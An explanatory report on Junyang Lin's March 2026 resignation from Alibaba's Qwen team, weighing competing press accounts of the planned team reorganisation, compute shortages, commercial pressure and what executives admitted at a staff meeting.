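# How Alibaba's management responded to Junyang Lin's resignation from Qwen in March 2026

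## Who was Junyang Lin, and where did Qwen sit inside Alibaba?

Junyang Lin led the technical work on Qwen, the family of AI models that the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company Alibaba develops, until he resigned in March 2026. He announced his resignation in a seven-word post on the social network X shortly after midnight on 4 March. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, addressed staff the same day. On 5 March the company confirmed the departure in a letter to employees (Pan and Chen, 2026, *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chief's exit*, Reuters). The letter announced a Foundation Model Task Force, a group of executives who would direct company-wide resources to model development. It left Lin's superior, Zhou Jingren, in charge of the laboratory where Qwen's researchers worked. Wu also promised to keep publishing models openly, according to Li (2026),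 in *Alibaba committed to AI advancement amid leadership shake up*.

Alibaba said little in public. Neither the company nor the departing researchers answered Pan and Chen on 4 March. Most of what outsiders know about that week comes from two Chinese news outlets, LatePost and 36Kr, which relied on unnamed employees and accounts of a closed meeting. Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead* gives both outlets' reports in English, and KrASIA published an edited translation of 36Kr's. The accounts agree on the order of events but differ on several dates.

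### Why a cloud company gives models away

Qwen began as a series of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers use to build many products. The team that trains them is also called Qwen. In November 2025 Alibaba launched a consumer assistant called the Qwen app, and shortly before Lin resigned, the company put all its AI work under the Qwen brand.

Alibaba has released more than 400 open-weight Qwen models since 2023. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. Once a company publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and train it further for a special purpose. Alibaba and most reporters call this "open source". The company keeps some flagship models closed, and customers can use those only through its own service.

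Qwen's open models come in many sizes. On the day Lin's post appeared, the software developer Simon Willison listed the Qwen 3.5 generation in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen* (2026). His list runs from a model with 397 billion parameters, published on 17 February, which takes up 807 gigabytes, to versions with 2 billion and 0.8 billion. The 2-billion version needs under 5 gigabytes. Zhou Jingren had explained the range of sizes a year earlier in a LatePost interview, published in English as Pandaily's *The Mind Behind Qwen3*. He said that in the previous generation, a 4-billion-parameter model suited phones, an 8-billion one suited personal computers and cars, and companies liked 32 billion best.

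Releasing Qwen models for free can bring Alibaba cloud customers and help it improve the models. A firm or university can try a model of a suitable size at no cost. If the trial leads to a working product, that product needs servers, and some of these users then buy services from Alibaba Cloud. Developers also report faults early, and the Qwen team used that feedback in later rounds of training. KrASIA describes both benefits. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, made the cloud argument in Dubai a month before Lin left. Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026) records him contrasting companies that only make models, and struggle to earn anything from free ones, with companies that can earn from the cloud services the models run on. Alibaba is well placed to do this. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026) cites the research firm Gartner, which ranked it as the world's fourth-largest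 seller of basic cloud infrastructure in 2025, and the largest in Asia-Pacific.

The money the free models bring in is much harder to estimate, because people who download Qwen don't have to run it on Alibaba's servers. Alibaba Cloud's revenue grew 34% in the September quarter of 2025, but that figure does not separate customers who came because of Qwen from those who would have come anyway. LatePost's interviewer challenged Zhou with a saying by Harry Shum, Zhou's former Microsoft colleague, that the market leader always stays closed and the runner-up opens its source. Zhou replied that staying closed was riskier, because open technology at least catches up with closed technology and often develops faster, and he gave Android and the data-processing system Spark as examples. Qwen was widely adopted, with Alibaba counting over a billion downloads by February 2026 and Fortune (2026) reporting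 three billion in August.

### Pre-training, post-training and compute

Much of the dispute around Lin's exit was about who should control each stage of building a model. The first stage is pre-training, a single long run on very large amounts of data that produces a model that can adapt to many tasks. Before pre-training became standard, according to Zhou, quoted in Pandaily, engineers chose and labelled data for one problem at a time, and a system that recognised faces was of little use for recognising other objects.

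Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and skills. For Qwen3, published in April 2025, the team used this stage to give one model two modes, one that reasons step by step for mathematics and programming and one that answers simple requests quickly. Zhou called this far harder than training a model that only reasons step by step, because the model has to learn two different output patterns at once.

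Both stages use compute, which is a company's available computing capacity, mainly AI chips. Each reply a finished model gives to a customer or app user also uses compute, so researchers and the business compete for the same chips. Large training runs also need infrastructure engineers to build the systems they run on.

By early 2026 Lin's team had its own people for pre-training, post-training and infrastructure. The infrastructure group was recent, as an Alibaba Cloud platform called PAI had done most of that work until mid-2025, according to LatePost's account in Geopolitechs. When Lin resigned, his superiors were planning to split the team by function.

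### From Lin up to the chief executive

The core Qwen team had just over 100 people, by 36Kr's count. It belonged to Tongyi Lab, Alibaba's AI research laboratory, which also had teams for image and video generation (Wan, or Tongyi Wanxiang) and speech (Bailing).

Lin reported to Zhou Jingren, who ran Tongyi Lab and was chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud. Zhou had joined Alibaba from Microsoft in 2015, led research at its DAMO Academy, and once ran search and recommendation for the shopping site Taobao. Zhou Hao and Zhou Chang, who also appear in this report, held different positions.

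Eddie Wu, whom Chinese reports call Wu Yongming, ranked above Zhou Jingren. He is a co-founder of Alibaba, and the company's profile of him, *Eddie Wu*, dates his appointment as group chief executive to September 2023. In April 2025, LatePost described him as chief executive of Alibaba Cloud as well. If he still held both posts in March 2026, Zhou was the only manager between him and Lin.

Two more executives took part in the response. Wu Zeming, the group's chief technology officer since December 2022, served on the task force with Eddie Wu and Zhou Jingren. He joined Taobao in 2004, and Alibaba describes him as the main force behind the technology of its e-commerce business. Some reports call him Fan Yu, his company nickname. Jiang Fang, or Jane Jiang in English, answered questions at the staff meeting on 4 March. She has been chief people officer since April 2023 and was on the team that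 started Alibaba in 1999, according to Alibaba's *Jane Jiang*.

### Lin's career

Lin was born in 1993 and took a master's degree in linguistics at Peking University. His first degree was in English, according to Caixin's *In Profile* (2026), or in computer science, according to City News Service's *Tech Chief of Alibaba's Qwen Team Abruptly Steps Down* (2026). He joined DAMO Academy as an algorithm engineer in 2019, straight from university. One of his early projects was KOBE, which generated personalised product descriptions for Taobao, according to his biography from AI Engineer, a conference where he spoke in 2025. He also worked on M6 and OFA, two of Alibaba's important early AI models.

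In late 2022 Alibaba moved DAMO's language and vision researchers into its cloud division, formed Tongyi Lab from them and put Lin in charge of Qwen. Caixin and City News Service both give that date. KrASIA also gives 2022 but says Lin took over after the previous technical head, Zhou Chang, left, whereas Caixin reports that Zhou moved to ByteDance, a rival, in 2024. The simplest explanation is that both men had leading roles for a time, though no outlet says so outright.

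Alibaba launched a closed model called Tongyi Qianwen in April 2023. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* describes Qwen as a side project that broke through late that year, after its first open release in August. Lin later led development of Qwen3-Max, a model with more than a trillion parameters, and then of the small Qwen 3.5 models. In 2025, at 32, he became the youngest employee to reach P10, one of Alibaba's highest technical ranks.

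Many developers outside China treated Lin as the person behind Qwen's openness, but LatePost called Zhou Jingren the main decision-maker on open models, and insiders told Caixin much the same. Former members of the model team told 36Kr that leaders including Zhou Chang and Lin had pushed the open-model policy and carried it out. These accounts are compatible if Zhou Jingren set the policy and Lin put it into practice. In that case, Alibaba lost the policy's best-known practitioner when Lin left, but the man with authority over it stayed.

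### 2 to 7 March 2026

On the evening of Monday 2 March, the Qwen team published four small Qwen 3.5 models meant for devices such as phones. Elon Musk praised their "intelligence density" on X, and Lin thanked him.

Lin handed in his resignation the following afternoon. TechNode and Geopolitechs take this from LatePost, and 36Kr confirmed the date separately. The news spread among a small group within the team, and one colleague reportedly broke down in tears. Reports differ on how final the resignation was at that point. Caixin's timeline has Lin completing the formalities by 3 March, while 36Kr reported on 4 March that he and Alibaba had not yet settled the details and that senior managers were still talking to him.

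Lin announced his resignation in a post at 00:11 Beijing time on Wednesday 4 March, writing "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." Some copies of the post are dated 3 March because of the time difference. He gave no reason and named no new employer. Around midday, Tongyi Lab called an emergency all-staff meeting. At about 2 p.m., Lin told his Qwen colleagues on WeChat to carry on as planned, but did not say whether he might return. Alibaba's shares fell 4% that day, but the Hong Kong market fell 2.8% on fears about the Iran war, so the news about Lin can account for only a small part of the loss.

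The staff letter of Thursday 5 March ended the uncertainty. Lin's last day was Saturday 7 March, and he posted a farewell on WeChat. DoNews' *林俊旸*, a page of dated headlines about him, summarizes it as saying this was all he could do for Qwen.

### Who else left

Yu Bowen, the head of post-training, resigned at almost the same time as Lin. He had joined DAMO Academy in 2022 with a doctorate from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and he led work on Qwen-Instruct, the models trained to follow instructions. Caixin's *Alibaba’s AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026) dates his resignation to Wednesday 4 March, as does Reuters, citing LatePost. *Qwen AI Head Quits, Taking Alibaba's Top AI Staff Departures to Three* (Zhang, 2026) dates it to 2 March, apparently the only source to do so. Zhou Hao, a former Google DeepMind researcher who had joined Alibaba that January and reported directly to Zhou Jingren,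 took over Yu's duties.

Hui Binyuan's departure causes the most confusion. He led Qwen's work on programming models and had already left for Meta in January 2026, according to Caixin, LatePost and others. After Lin's announcement, however, he posted "bye qwen, me too", and both *Qwen Core Team Resigns* (Zhang and Xing, 2026) and the 36Kr article that Willison quotes list him among those who quit after Lin did. The January date is better supported, and the post reads most naturally as a late public goodbye. Reuters likewise called Lin the third senior Qwen figure to leave in 2026, after Hui and Yu.

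Kaixin Li, a more junior researcher with a doctorate from the National University of Singapore, announced his departure that day. He had been a core contributor to Qwen 3.5 and to the team's vision and programming models. 36Kr reported that several younger researchers also resigned the same day, but did not name them or say how many there were.

Lin himself founded a start-up rather than moving to a competitor. Company records show that its main Chinese entity dated from 13 May, although in June his website still described him as an independent researcher. On 12 August he announced the company as Pragmatik Labs, a Shanghai start-up developing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) for digital and physical settings. China Daily's *Ex-Alibaba Qwen engineer launches new AI startup in Shanghai* (2026) names the venture-capital firms Gaorong Ventures and HSG as lead investors.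 Tencent, one of Alibaba's main rivals in AI, also invested.

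## Why did Lin resign?

Lin gave no reason in his post of 4 March, and he does not appear to have given one since. In *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, an essay he published later that month, he discussed some of Qwen's technical mistakes but not his exit. *腾讯跟投阿里千问前负责人，林俊旸相信AGI“应以此为目标”* (陈, 2026) reported that when he launched Pragmatik Labs in August, he talked about the company's name, which refers both to his training in linguistics and to pragmatism. Bloomberg asked him for comment through X and got no reply, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

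The explanations for Lin's resignation come from people other than Lin, nearly all unnamed. Reporters have variously blamed a reorganisation that shrank Lin's job, rivalry with other team leaders, and pressure to earn money from Qwen. The reorganisation is the best-supported explanation because outlets with quite different sympathies report it.

### The plan to break up the team

Lin's team built language models, programming models and multimodal models, which work with images or sound as well as text, and it had its own people for infrastructure and each stage of training. According to the LatePost report in Geopolitechs, Tongyi Lab planned to replace this arrangement with separate teams within the lab for pre-training, post-training, text, multimodal work and other functions.

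According to 36Kr's account in KrASIA, the lab would divide Qwen into units for pre-training, post-training, visual understanding, image generation and other work, then merge them with other Tongyi teams, including Wan and Bailing. Qwen's image-generation researchers would presumably have joined Wan, and its speech researchers Bailing. Neither outlet reports where the infrastructure engineers would go, although executives told staff on 4 March that Alibaba would coordinate infrastructure across the group.

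Under the old arrangement, if a new Qwen model was weak at programming, Lin could decide whether to change the pre-training data, the post-training or the underlying systems, because the people responsible for all three worked for him. Under the plan, the heads of different teams would make those choices, and Zhou Jingren would be the lowest-ranking manager with authority over all of them. LatePost reported that the plan reduced Lin's management scope, but no outlet has reported which team, if any, he would have kept. Recode China AI pointed out that leading only one part of Qwen would also have left him with fewer chips.

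Post-training was the clearest example of the control Lin stood to lose. Yu Bowen had run it within Lin's team, but Zhou Hao, who was expected to replace Yu, reported directly to Zhou Jingren. Even if Lin had stayed, he would have lost control of that stage unless Alibaba changed the reporting line. A change was still possible on 4 March, when 36Kr reported that Zhou Hao's formal role was under discussion.

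Two unnamed sources who spoke to China Daily described the reorganisation in friendlier terms than LatePost's sources did. Cheng (2026), in *Sources*, cites one who said that a reshuffle of responsibilities triggered the resignation, as Alibaba made Qwen a priority for the whole group. The other said that Lin's role changed while the company was expanding the team and hiring more senior researchers, and that he resigned after declining to accept the change. Alibaba's executives also described the reorganisation to staff as an expansion. The China Daily sources agree with LatePost's, though, that Lin's job was changing and that he didn't want the new one.

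Some people claimed that Alibaba had forced Lin out. 36Kr established that he submitted his resignation himself, which rules out a formal dismissal but doesn't show whether he could reasonably have accepted the job on offer.

### Why Lin wanted one team

Over the previous year Lin had argued repeatedly that the people working on pre-training, post-training and infrastructure should work more closely together. Caixin reported that he also wanted Qwen's infrastructure to be more independent. A person familiar with the matter told 36Kr that from 2025 Lin tried to bring together staff working on language, images, video and code to train models more efficiently. Qwen at one point proposed a merger with the Wan team. After the proposal failed, Qwen built its own image model, Qwen-Image.

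Lin had himself wanted to merge Qwen and Wan into one larger group. The lab's plan would have joined only parts of Qwen to parts of Wan and left the rest elsewhere.

His March essay helps to explain the technical side of his view, although it is about training systems and never mentions Alibaba's organisation chart. Much of post-training now relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. A mathematics answer is quick to check, but an agent that writes software has to run its code, wait for the test results and try again. Lin writes that unless engineers design for this, the chips producing the attempts sit idle until the tests finish, the chips updating the model run short of completed attempts, and experiments slow down. Fixing this involves both the training method and the infrastructure, so a post-training team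 that has to ask another department for every infrastructure change will probably take longer to find a solution.

The essay also contains a counterexample. Lin concedes that "we did not get everything right" in combining Qwen3's reasoning and quick-answer modes. The two modes needed different data, and without careful selection the combined model could be mediocre at both. Later in 2025 Qwen released separate versions, which let its teams work on each mode's problems more cleanly. This decision was about models, not departments, but it shows that Lin accepted separation where he thought the work called for it.

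### The case for the split

As Qwen grew, it began to duplicate other teams' work. It was developing vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements, while a Tongyi team under Xu Zhuhong worked on something similar. According to 智东西's *林俊旸官宣AI创企语用科技！腾讯投了，做Agent* (2026), Lin disclosed in October 2025 that he had set up a robotics team inside Qwen. Qwen-Image overlapped with Wan, and Qwen's speech models overlapped with Bailing's. Qwen's infrastructure group had taken over work from PAI, which served several Tongyi teams. LatePost observed that Qwen was coming to resemble a complete AI laboratory.

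Zhou Jingren had few chips and jobs to divide among all these groups. 36Kr put the staff of Qwen and the other Tongyi teams together at only a few hundred, against nearly 2,000 reported at Seed, the equivalent division of ByteDance. When two groups in a lab that small both build image generators, they collect similar data and run similar experiments. A single pre-training team could do that work once for several models. The reports don't show executives making this argument in detail, but it is reasonable and doesn't depend on hostility to Lin or to open models.

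Alibaba's competitors differ in how they organise model development. ByteDance divides work on its main Doubao models into pre-training and post-training, and Caixin described separation as the market trend. The year before Lin resigned, Tencent put model training and infrastructure under one researcher, Yao Shunyu, which was closer to the approach Lin favoured.

The timing is harder to defend. LatePost noted that companies usually break up a research team after a clear setback, whereas Alibaba did it when Qwen's reputation and morale were both fairly strong. The timing also puzzled Recode China AI. The separation between training stages doesn't seem to have lasted at the top either. Liu Dayiheng, who had led Qwen's reinforcement learning, took charge of pre-training, post-training and programming after Lin left, and appeared in public as the head of Qwen in September 2026, according to 字母榜's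 *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* (2026). Image generation and speech may well have stayed elsewhere, but Alibaba gave Liu a good part of the responsibilities it had been about to take from Lin.

### Rivals inside the lab

Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, published a different account on 6 March. In *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says*, Lu (2026) cites a source close to Qwen who tied the resignation to Alibaba's "racehorse" system. Large Chinese internet companies sometimes use this system, assigning several teams to the same important project so that they can compare approaches before committing to one.

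In this account, Lin's opponent was Steven Hoi, a former professor at Singapore Management University. Hoi joined Alibaba in February 2025 as chief scientist of a consumer products division. That September he moved to Tongyi Lab to work on models that interact with people through several media. He and Lin both reported to Zhou Jingren. The source expected Zhou Hao to become the next competitor.

According to this account, which comes from one unnamed person, Lin beat Hoi. Hoi's results were reportedly disappointing, while Lin's team delivered Qwen 3.5 over the Lunar New Year holiday. Losing to Hoi therefore can't be why Lin left. If he had a grievance, it was more likely that Alibaba promptly hired another rival at the same level after he had beaten Hoi. Recode China AI's report that Lin did not easily accept the arrangement with Zhou Hao gives this some support.

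LatePost and a Qwen insider who spoke to 36Kr, however, both expected Zhou Hao to take over post-training for Qwen itself. That would have put him in charge of one stage of Lin's model, which doesn't look much like a race, since a competitor would have built a second model with a second team. The wider plan was also to merge overlapping teams, which would tend to end internal races. LatePost did write about a horse-race system that week, but the system was ByteDance's.

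Lin and Hoi may have competed in late 2025, and the reorganisation may have been partly an attempt to stop the duplication. Executives told staff on 4 March that internal politics had nothing to do with the changes. This hardly weakens Yicai's account, since a company can deliberately run competing teams without regarding it as politics.

### Pressure to earn money

LatePost reported on 4 March that some people at Alibaba doubted the commercial value of open models. Alibaba sells access to its models through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model, and charges for each use. A customer who can download a good Qwen model for free has less reason to pay. LatePost also heard that some executives were not fully satisfied with Qwen 3.5 and called it a "half-finished product".

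A month later the Financial Times' *China’s Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI* connected these doubts to Lin, reporting that senior management had put him under growing pressure over the resources used to train open models. The pressure was particularly strong after three smaller Chinese AI companies, MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot, released models around the Lunar New Year that outperformed Qwen at coding. A person familiar with Alibaba's strategy complained that Lin's team was "too focused on benchmark rankings and open source" (benchmarks are standard tests for comparing models) and that this brought no value to the cloud business.

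The newspaper's sources spoke after Lin left, when Alibaba was keeping its leading new models closed, and that change may have influenced how they explained his departure. The person who criticised Lin's priorities was not a neutral observer, having also praised Zhou Jingren as capable and in control. But LatePost had described the doubts about revenue on the day Lin's post appeared, before anyone knew what Alibaba would do next. Bloomberg's August report, as ifeng relayed it, also linked his exit to internal questions about the open strategy.

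Figures from the time show why executives might have been impatient. The table combines figures Lu published with app statistics from *Alibaba steps up focus on Qwen LLM* (Li, 2026).

| Measure | Period | Alibaba | Competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of open models | Total by March 2026 | Over 1 billion | DeepSeek: over 50 million |
| Weekly use on OpenRouter | 16–22 February 2026 | Qwen outside the top five | MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek models in the top five |
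| Share of China's AI cloud market | First half of 2025 | 27% | ByteDance's Volcano Engine: 49.2% |
| Peak daily users of the AI app | Spring Festival 2026 | 73.5 million | ByteDance's Doubao: 145 million |

Qwen was far ahead on downloads but behind on every measure closer to revenue. These numbers are weak evidence about the quality of Lin's work, and even weaker evidence against open models. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to models from many companies, so its ranking doesn't count people who run Qwen on their own machines, a major reason to download it. The ranking also covers the week when the first Qwen 3.5 model came out. The four competitors that Lu names from the ranking were open-weight models too, so openness can't explain why Qwen trailed them.

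Lu's cloud figures, which come from the research firm IDC, were more than half a year old when Lin resigned, so they may explain a long-standing worry at Alibaba but not a sudden decision in March. The app's audience depended heavily on promotion, and Alibaba had put 3 billion yuan into a holiday campaign. Zhang reported that Qwen's user numbers grew by 940%, faster than those of Doubao or Tencent's Yuanbao.

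People around Alibaba disagreed about whether open models were a commercial problem. A source close to Alibaba Cloud gave Lu much the same argument that Joe Tsai had made in Dubai, and added that open releases built the global influence needed to sell computing power. The Financial Times' source believed nearly the opposite. If senior managers were divided in the same way, Lin's budget would have depended on which manager he dealt with.

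Outsiders found the commercial explanation plausible. Jia Yangqing, a former Alibaba executive now at Nvidia, said it would be unusual if open-source ideals and business priorities had not clashed, but he called his comment "pure speculation".

### What Alibaba denied

Late on 5 March, Alibaba told China Daily that it had never assessed the base model team on commercial measures such as daily active users. It said the team's goal was to keep extending what models could do and eventually to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. Cheng reports that the company also rejected claims that it planned to change the direction of Qwen's development or introduce targets tied to user numbers.

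The denial addresses a specific rumour that management had set Qwen's researchers a user target and that people left because of it. LatePost, 36Kr, Yicai and the Financial Times never reported such a target, so the denial could be entirely true without contradicting their accounts.

Executives who think a research team costs too much can restrict it without scoring it on revenue. They can give it fewer chips than it asks for, stop it from hiring, make it justify each large training run, or give part of its work to another manager, while still formally assessing the researchers on the quality of their models. The Financial Times described pressure over resources, and LatePost described a change of structure. Alibaba addressed neither in its statement to China Daily, and it declined to comment when the Financial Times approached it in April.

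Alibaba's denial weighs against one version of the commercial explanation. Recode China AI suggested that download counts were no longer enough and that Alibaba now expected Qwen to support its sales to businesses and consumers. If that meant a new formal performance measure for the team, Alibaba has contradicted it, and Recode China AI offered no document or source that would settle the matter. Alibaba's strategy still makes it likely that the company informally expected Qwen to support sales.

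### Which explanations are compatible

The reorganisation best explains the timing. Lin had taken over Qwen's programming models when Hui Binyuan left in January, and in the last week of February he was still advertising jobs on that team. LatePost reported that his resignation surprised Alibaba. It looks more like a reaction to something recent than a long-planned departure, although people do sometimes recruit for a team they are about to leave. Poor communication, for which management apologised on 4 March, may have strengthened his reaction.

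Commercial pressure may have prompted the reorganisation. If executives thought Qwen was using too many chips on open models, moving its units under other managers would have given Zhou Jingren more control over how the chips were used. No outlet has shown that this was the motive, and the overlap between teams was reason enough to merge some of them. Separately, the pressure may have made Lin less willing to stay in a smaller job.

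A dispute over whether Qwen should be open at all is a less convincing explanation. Zhou Jingren, whom insiders credited with the open-model policy, was the manager who stood to gain authority from the split. If he and Lin disagreed about open models, it was more likely over how much to spend on them and who should decide than over whether to release them. Yicai's account fits the others if it means that Zhou Hao's arrival threatened Lin's position, but fits badly if it means that Alibaba intended to keep rival teams competing, since it was merging those teams at the time.

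Recode China AI mentions another irritant, Lin's public remark in January that China had less than a 20% chance of winning the AI race, but doubts that it directly caused his resignation.

Lin also had other options if he refused. According to LatePost, investors and large companies had already approached him, some with job offers and others hoping he would start a business. TechNode's *Ex-Qwen chief’s Pragmatik Labs raises funding at $5 billion valuation* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that investors valued his new company at $5 billion by November. Its work on physical agents has brought him back to robotics, one of the areas where Qwen had overlapped with another Tongyi team. None of these reports says that he had decided to found a company before he resigned.

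## What did executives tell the staff on 4 March, and what did they admit?

About twelve hours after Lin's post, Tongyi Lab called all its staff to an emergency meeting, where Eddie Wu, Jiang Fang and Zhou Jingren took questions. 36Kr published the fullest account the same day. English readers know it mainly from the translation in Geopolitechs and the edited version in KrASIA. Neither names anyone who described the meeting. Willison also posted Google Translate versions of some passages on his blog. Geopolitechs and Willison put the start of the meeting at about 1 p.m., while KrASIA puts it at around noon.

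Other Alibaba executives attended, along with members of the Qwen team and the lab's other teams, some of which were due to absorb parts of Qwen. Liu Dayiheng, the reinforcement-learning lead who later became head of Qwen, spoke for several colleagues.

Liu and his colleagues asked about the plan to split the team, the arrival of Zhou Hao, the models Qwen would build next, and resources. Lin's exit had made the question of resources more pressing. More than one team member told 36Kr that Lin's leadership was a main reason Qwen had achieved so much with fewer resources than its competitors.

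### An expansion, not a cut

The executives' main message was that the reorganisation would expand Qwen, not shrink it, and would need more resources. They said it had nothing to do with internal politics. Jiang said the company was growing fast and wanted to bring in more people. The executives said repeatedly that Qwen's foundation model was the top priority for the whole group, and that competing with other companies' models was not Qwen's job alone. Alibaba would therefore coordinate model development and infrastructure at group level.

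The promised group-wide effort can provide chips and engineers that a team of about a hundred people can't get for itself, but it also moves decisions away from the researchers and further up the company. Lin had wanted Qwen's infrastructure to be more independent, so management was offering help in a form he had argued against.

The executives denied downsizing, but that didn't answer the question about the split either. Alibaba could hire more researchers and still divide them among several managers, which Lin objected to. No account of the meeting mentions an executive offering to drop or delay the plan, or giving a specific answer about future models.

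Staff don't seem to have got a clear answer about Zhou Hao. 36Kr reported that his role and reporting line were still under discussion, but the English versions disagree about which rumour this was meant to correct. According to Geopolitechs, people had speculated that he would manage Lin and his teams, but according to KrASIA, the rumour was that he would replace Lin. The first could have been a reason for Lin to resign, while the second might only have been a guess about what would happen afterwards. Willison thought Alibaba had put a researcher from Google's Gemini team in charge of Qwen and that this might have triggered the resignation, but he said he had not confirmed it. 36Kr's account doesn't support the idea that Zhou Hao already ran Qwen.

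Zhou Hao had joined Quark, Alibaba's AI search and assistant app, in January and moved to Tongyi Lab afterwards, according to KrASIA. The likely new boss of Qwen's post-training researchers had therefore been in the lab for two months at most.

36Kr reported no definite news from the meeting on whether Lin might come back, but said senior managers were still in close contact with him. Recode China AI concluded that he had little chance of returning. It reported that the head of human resources, evidently Jiang, said the company put nobody on a pedestal and would not make exceptions at any cost. Both reports could be right if Alibaba wanted Lin to stay but would not change the reorganisation to keep him.

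### Why could outsiders get chips more easily?

The sharpest questions went to Zhou Jingren. Some employees asked him why outside customers could easily buy computing capacity from Alibaba Cloud while Alibaba's own researchers were short of it and faced limits on hiring. Geopolitechs' translation gives start-ups that build large models as an example of these customers, while KrASIA mentions only start-ups. Geopolitechs' wording makes the complaint more serious because it means Alibaba was selling computing capacity to Qwen's competitors.

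Zhou acknowledged that resources were tight. Geopolitechs translates him as saying the team was currently short of resources, while KrASIA translates him as saying it had long been short. If KrASIA is right, Zhou was admitting to a problem management had left unsolved for some time. He said the difference between inside and outside access had various historical causes and that the company was working on a broader plan, but he didn't explain the causes or describe the plan.

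One likely cause is Alibaba's cloud business. In April, the Financial Times reported that renting out AI chips brought in most of Alibaba's AI-related cloud revenue. Alibaba can't rent out chips while Qwen is using them. Rentals also bring in revenue quickly, whereas a training run may take months to produce a model and may never earn back its cost. A cloud company with this kind of business would tend to serve paying customers first, even if nobody had decided that Qwen mattered less. However, no account has Zhou giving this explanation.

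Zhou should have been able to give a fuller answer than almost anyone else at Alibaba, because he headed the laboratory that was short of capacity and was also chief technology officer of the business that sold it. According to Recode China AI, he suggested at the meeting that he too was marginalised within the company. If he said this, he may have meant that other people decided how chips were allocated.

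That would fit badly with the claim that internal politics played no part, since a senior manager would have been complaining about his lack of influence in front of his staff. It would also complicate the picture of Zhou as the manager who gained from the split, because he could have gained authority over Lin's researchers but still had little say over how many chips they got. But only Recode China AI reports the remark, in paraphrase, and it's hard to judge how seriously Zhou meant it.

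### What Wu should have known

Wu's best-known remark from the meeting is "I should have known about this earlier." Geopolitechs prints it as a heading, without naming the speaker, above the paragraph that introduces Wu. Willison quotes a machine translation of the same paragraph, in which Wu "frankly" tells employees something, but the sentence ends before the remark. The missing words are probably those in the heading, so the remark is almost certainly Wu's. KrASIA leaves it out.

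What Wu meant by "this" is less clear. He may have meant the reorganisation, the team's unhappiness with it, or Lin's resignation, which LatePost said had surprised the company. He may also have meant the researchers' shortage of chips. In Recode China AI's account, Wu apologised for poor communication about the limits on compute but insisted that Qwen had always been his first priority. Those two statements are easier to reconcile if he was saying that he hadn't known how severe the shortage was.

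If so, Wu was admitting a failure of oversight. A chief executive who calls a team his first priority should normally know whether it has enough chips, particularly when his company sells them. The remark would also imply that Zhou had not told him about the problem, or had described it as less serious than it was. This is the most plausible reading of the surviving wording, but it is not certain.

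### What Jiang conceded

Jiang made the clearest admission, saying in Geopolitechs' translation, "We didn't communicate this organizational change well enough." She said that new people inevitably change the shape of a team and that expansion always brings adjustments, then added, "We may not have handled this properly."

She admitted outright that communication had been poor, but was only tentative about the handling. Between the two admissions she defended the reorganisation, and she didn't say that Alibaba was wrong to split Qwen, hire Zhou Hao or reduce Lin's job. "This" in her last sentence most naturally refers to the reorganisation and the new hires that came with it. She may also have been thinking of how the company had treated Lin, but she didn't mention him in the words Geopolitechs quotes.

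KrASIA reports the admission about communication but not that Jiang also raised the possibility of poor handling, which is the more significant concession. Poor communication means management explained a decision badly, while poor handling could include bad timing, failing to consult the people affected or giving the wrong person too little reason to stay.

Better communication might have helped the wider team. Several employees told 36Kr, in KrASIA's version, that the lack of it had added to the tension. It would probably have helped Lin less. He had argued for a year that the stages of training belonged together, and Recode China AI reported that he did not easily accept the new arrangement with Zhou Hao. He seems to have understood the plan and rejected it. Jiang apologised mainly for how the plan was explained and did not address the disagreement over the plan itself.

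### How the accounts differ

The table lists the main remarks and shows which of the three English accounts include them.

| Remark | Speaker | Geopolitechs | KrASIA | Recode China AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reorganisation is an expansion | Executives generally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen is the top priority | Executives generally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internal politics played no part | Executives generally | Yes | Yes | No |
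| Resources are tight | Zhou | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outsiders' easier access to compute has historical causes | Zhou | Yes | Yes | No |
| He too is marginalised | Zhou | No | No | Yes |
| He should have known earlier | Wu | Yes | No | No |
| Communication about compute limits was poor | Wu | No | No | Yes |
| Communication about the reorganisation was poor | Jiang | Yes | Yes | No |
| Management may have handled the change badly | Jiang | Yes | No | No |
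| Alibaba will make no exceptions for Lin | Jiang | No | No | Yes |

Geopolitechs and KrASIA both translate 36Kr, so they count as one source. Recode China AI may have had a separate source, since it includes three remarks that neither translation has, but it could also have drawn on 36Kr's Chinese text or the same leak. It mentions a "disclosed" meeting without saying who disclosed it. The points in all three accounts are reasonably safe, and most are ones management would have been happy to see in print. Apart from Zhou's admission that resources were tight, the admissions are less well supported.

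The people who talked to 36Kr probably also had a point of view. An unhappy Qwen researcher would probably remember an apology and the awkward question about chips, and be less likely to pass on a long explanation of why the reorganisation made sense. That might be one reason the published answers are so short. But the account presents management's case prominently, which suggests that 36Kr either spoke to people on both sides or took care to include management's view.

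### Did Alibaba admit mishandling a commercial shift?

In these accounts, the executives' admissions concern the reorganisation, how management communicated it, and the shortage of compute. None of the accounts reports an executive admitting that Alibaba mishandled a move towards a more commercial AI strategy. Readers could easily get that impression, though, because several articles put the apology close to a commercial explanation for Lin's exit.

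CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026) comes closest to reporting an admission about commercial strategy. It reports that executives acknowledged insufficient communication about the restructuring. Two paragraphs later, it says that the personnel changes reflected an attempt to balance open models against revenue, but it doesn't attribute this to anyone at Alibaba. A one-sentence summary could merge the two statements into an admission about commercial strategy, but the article doesn't say that executives made one.

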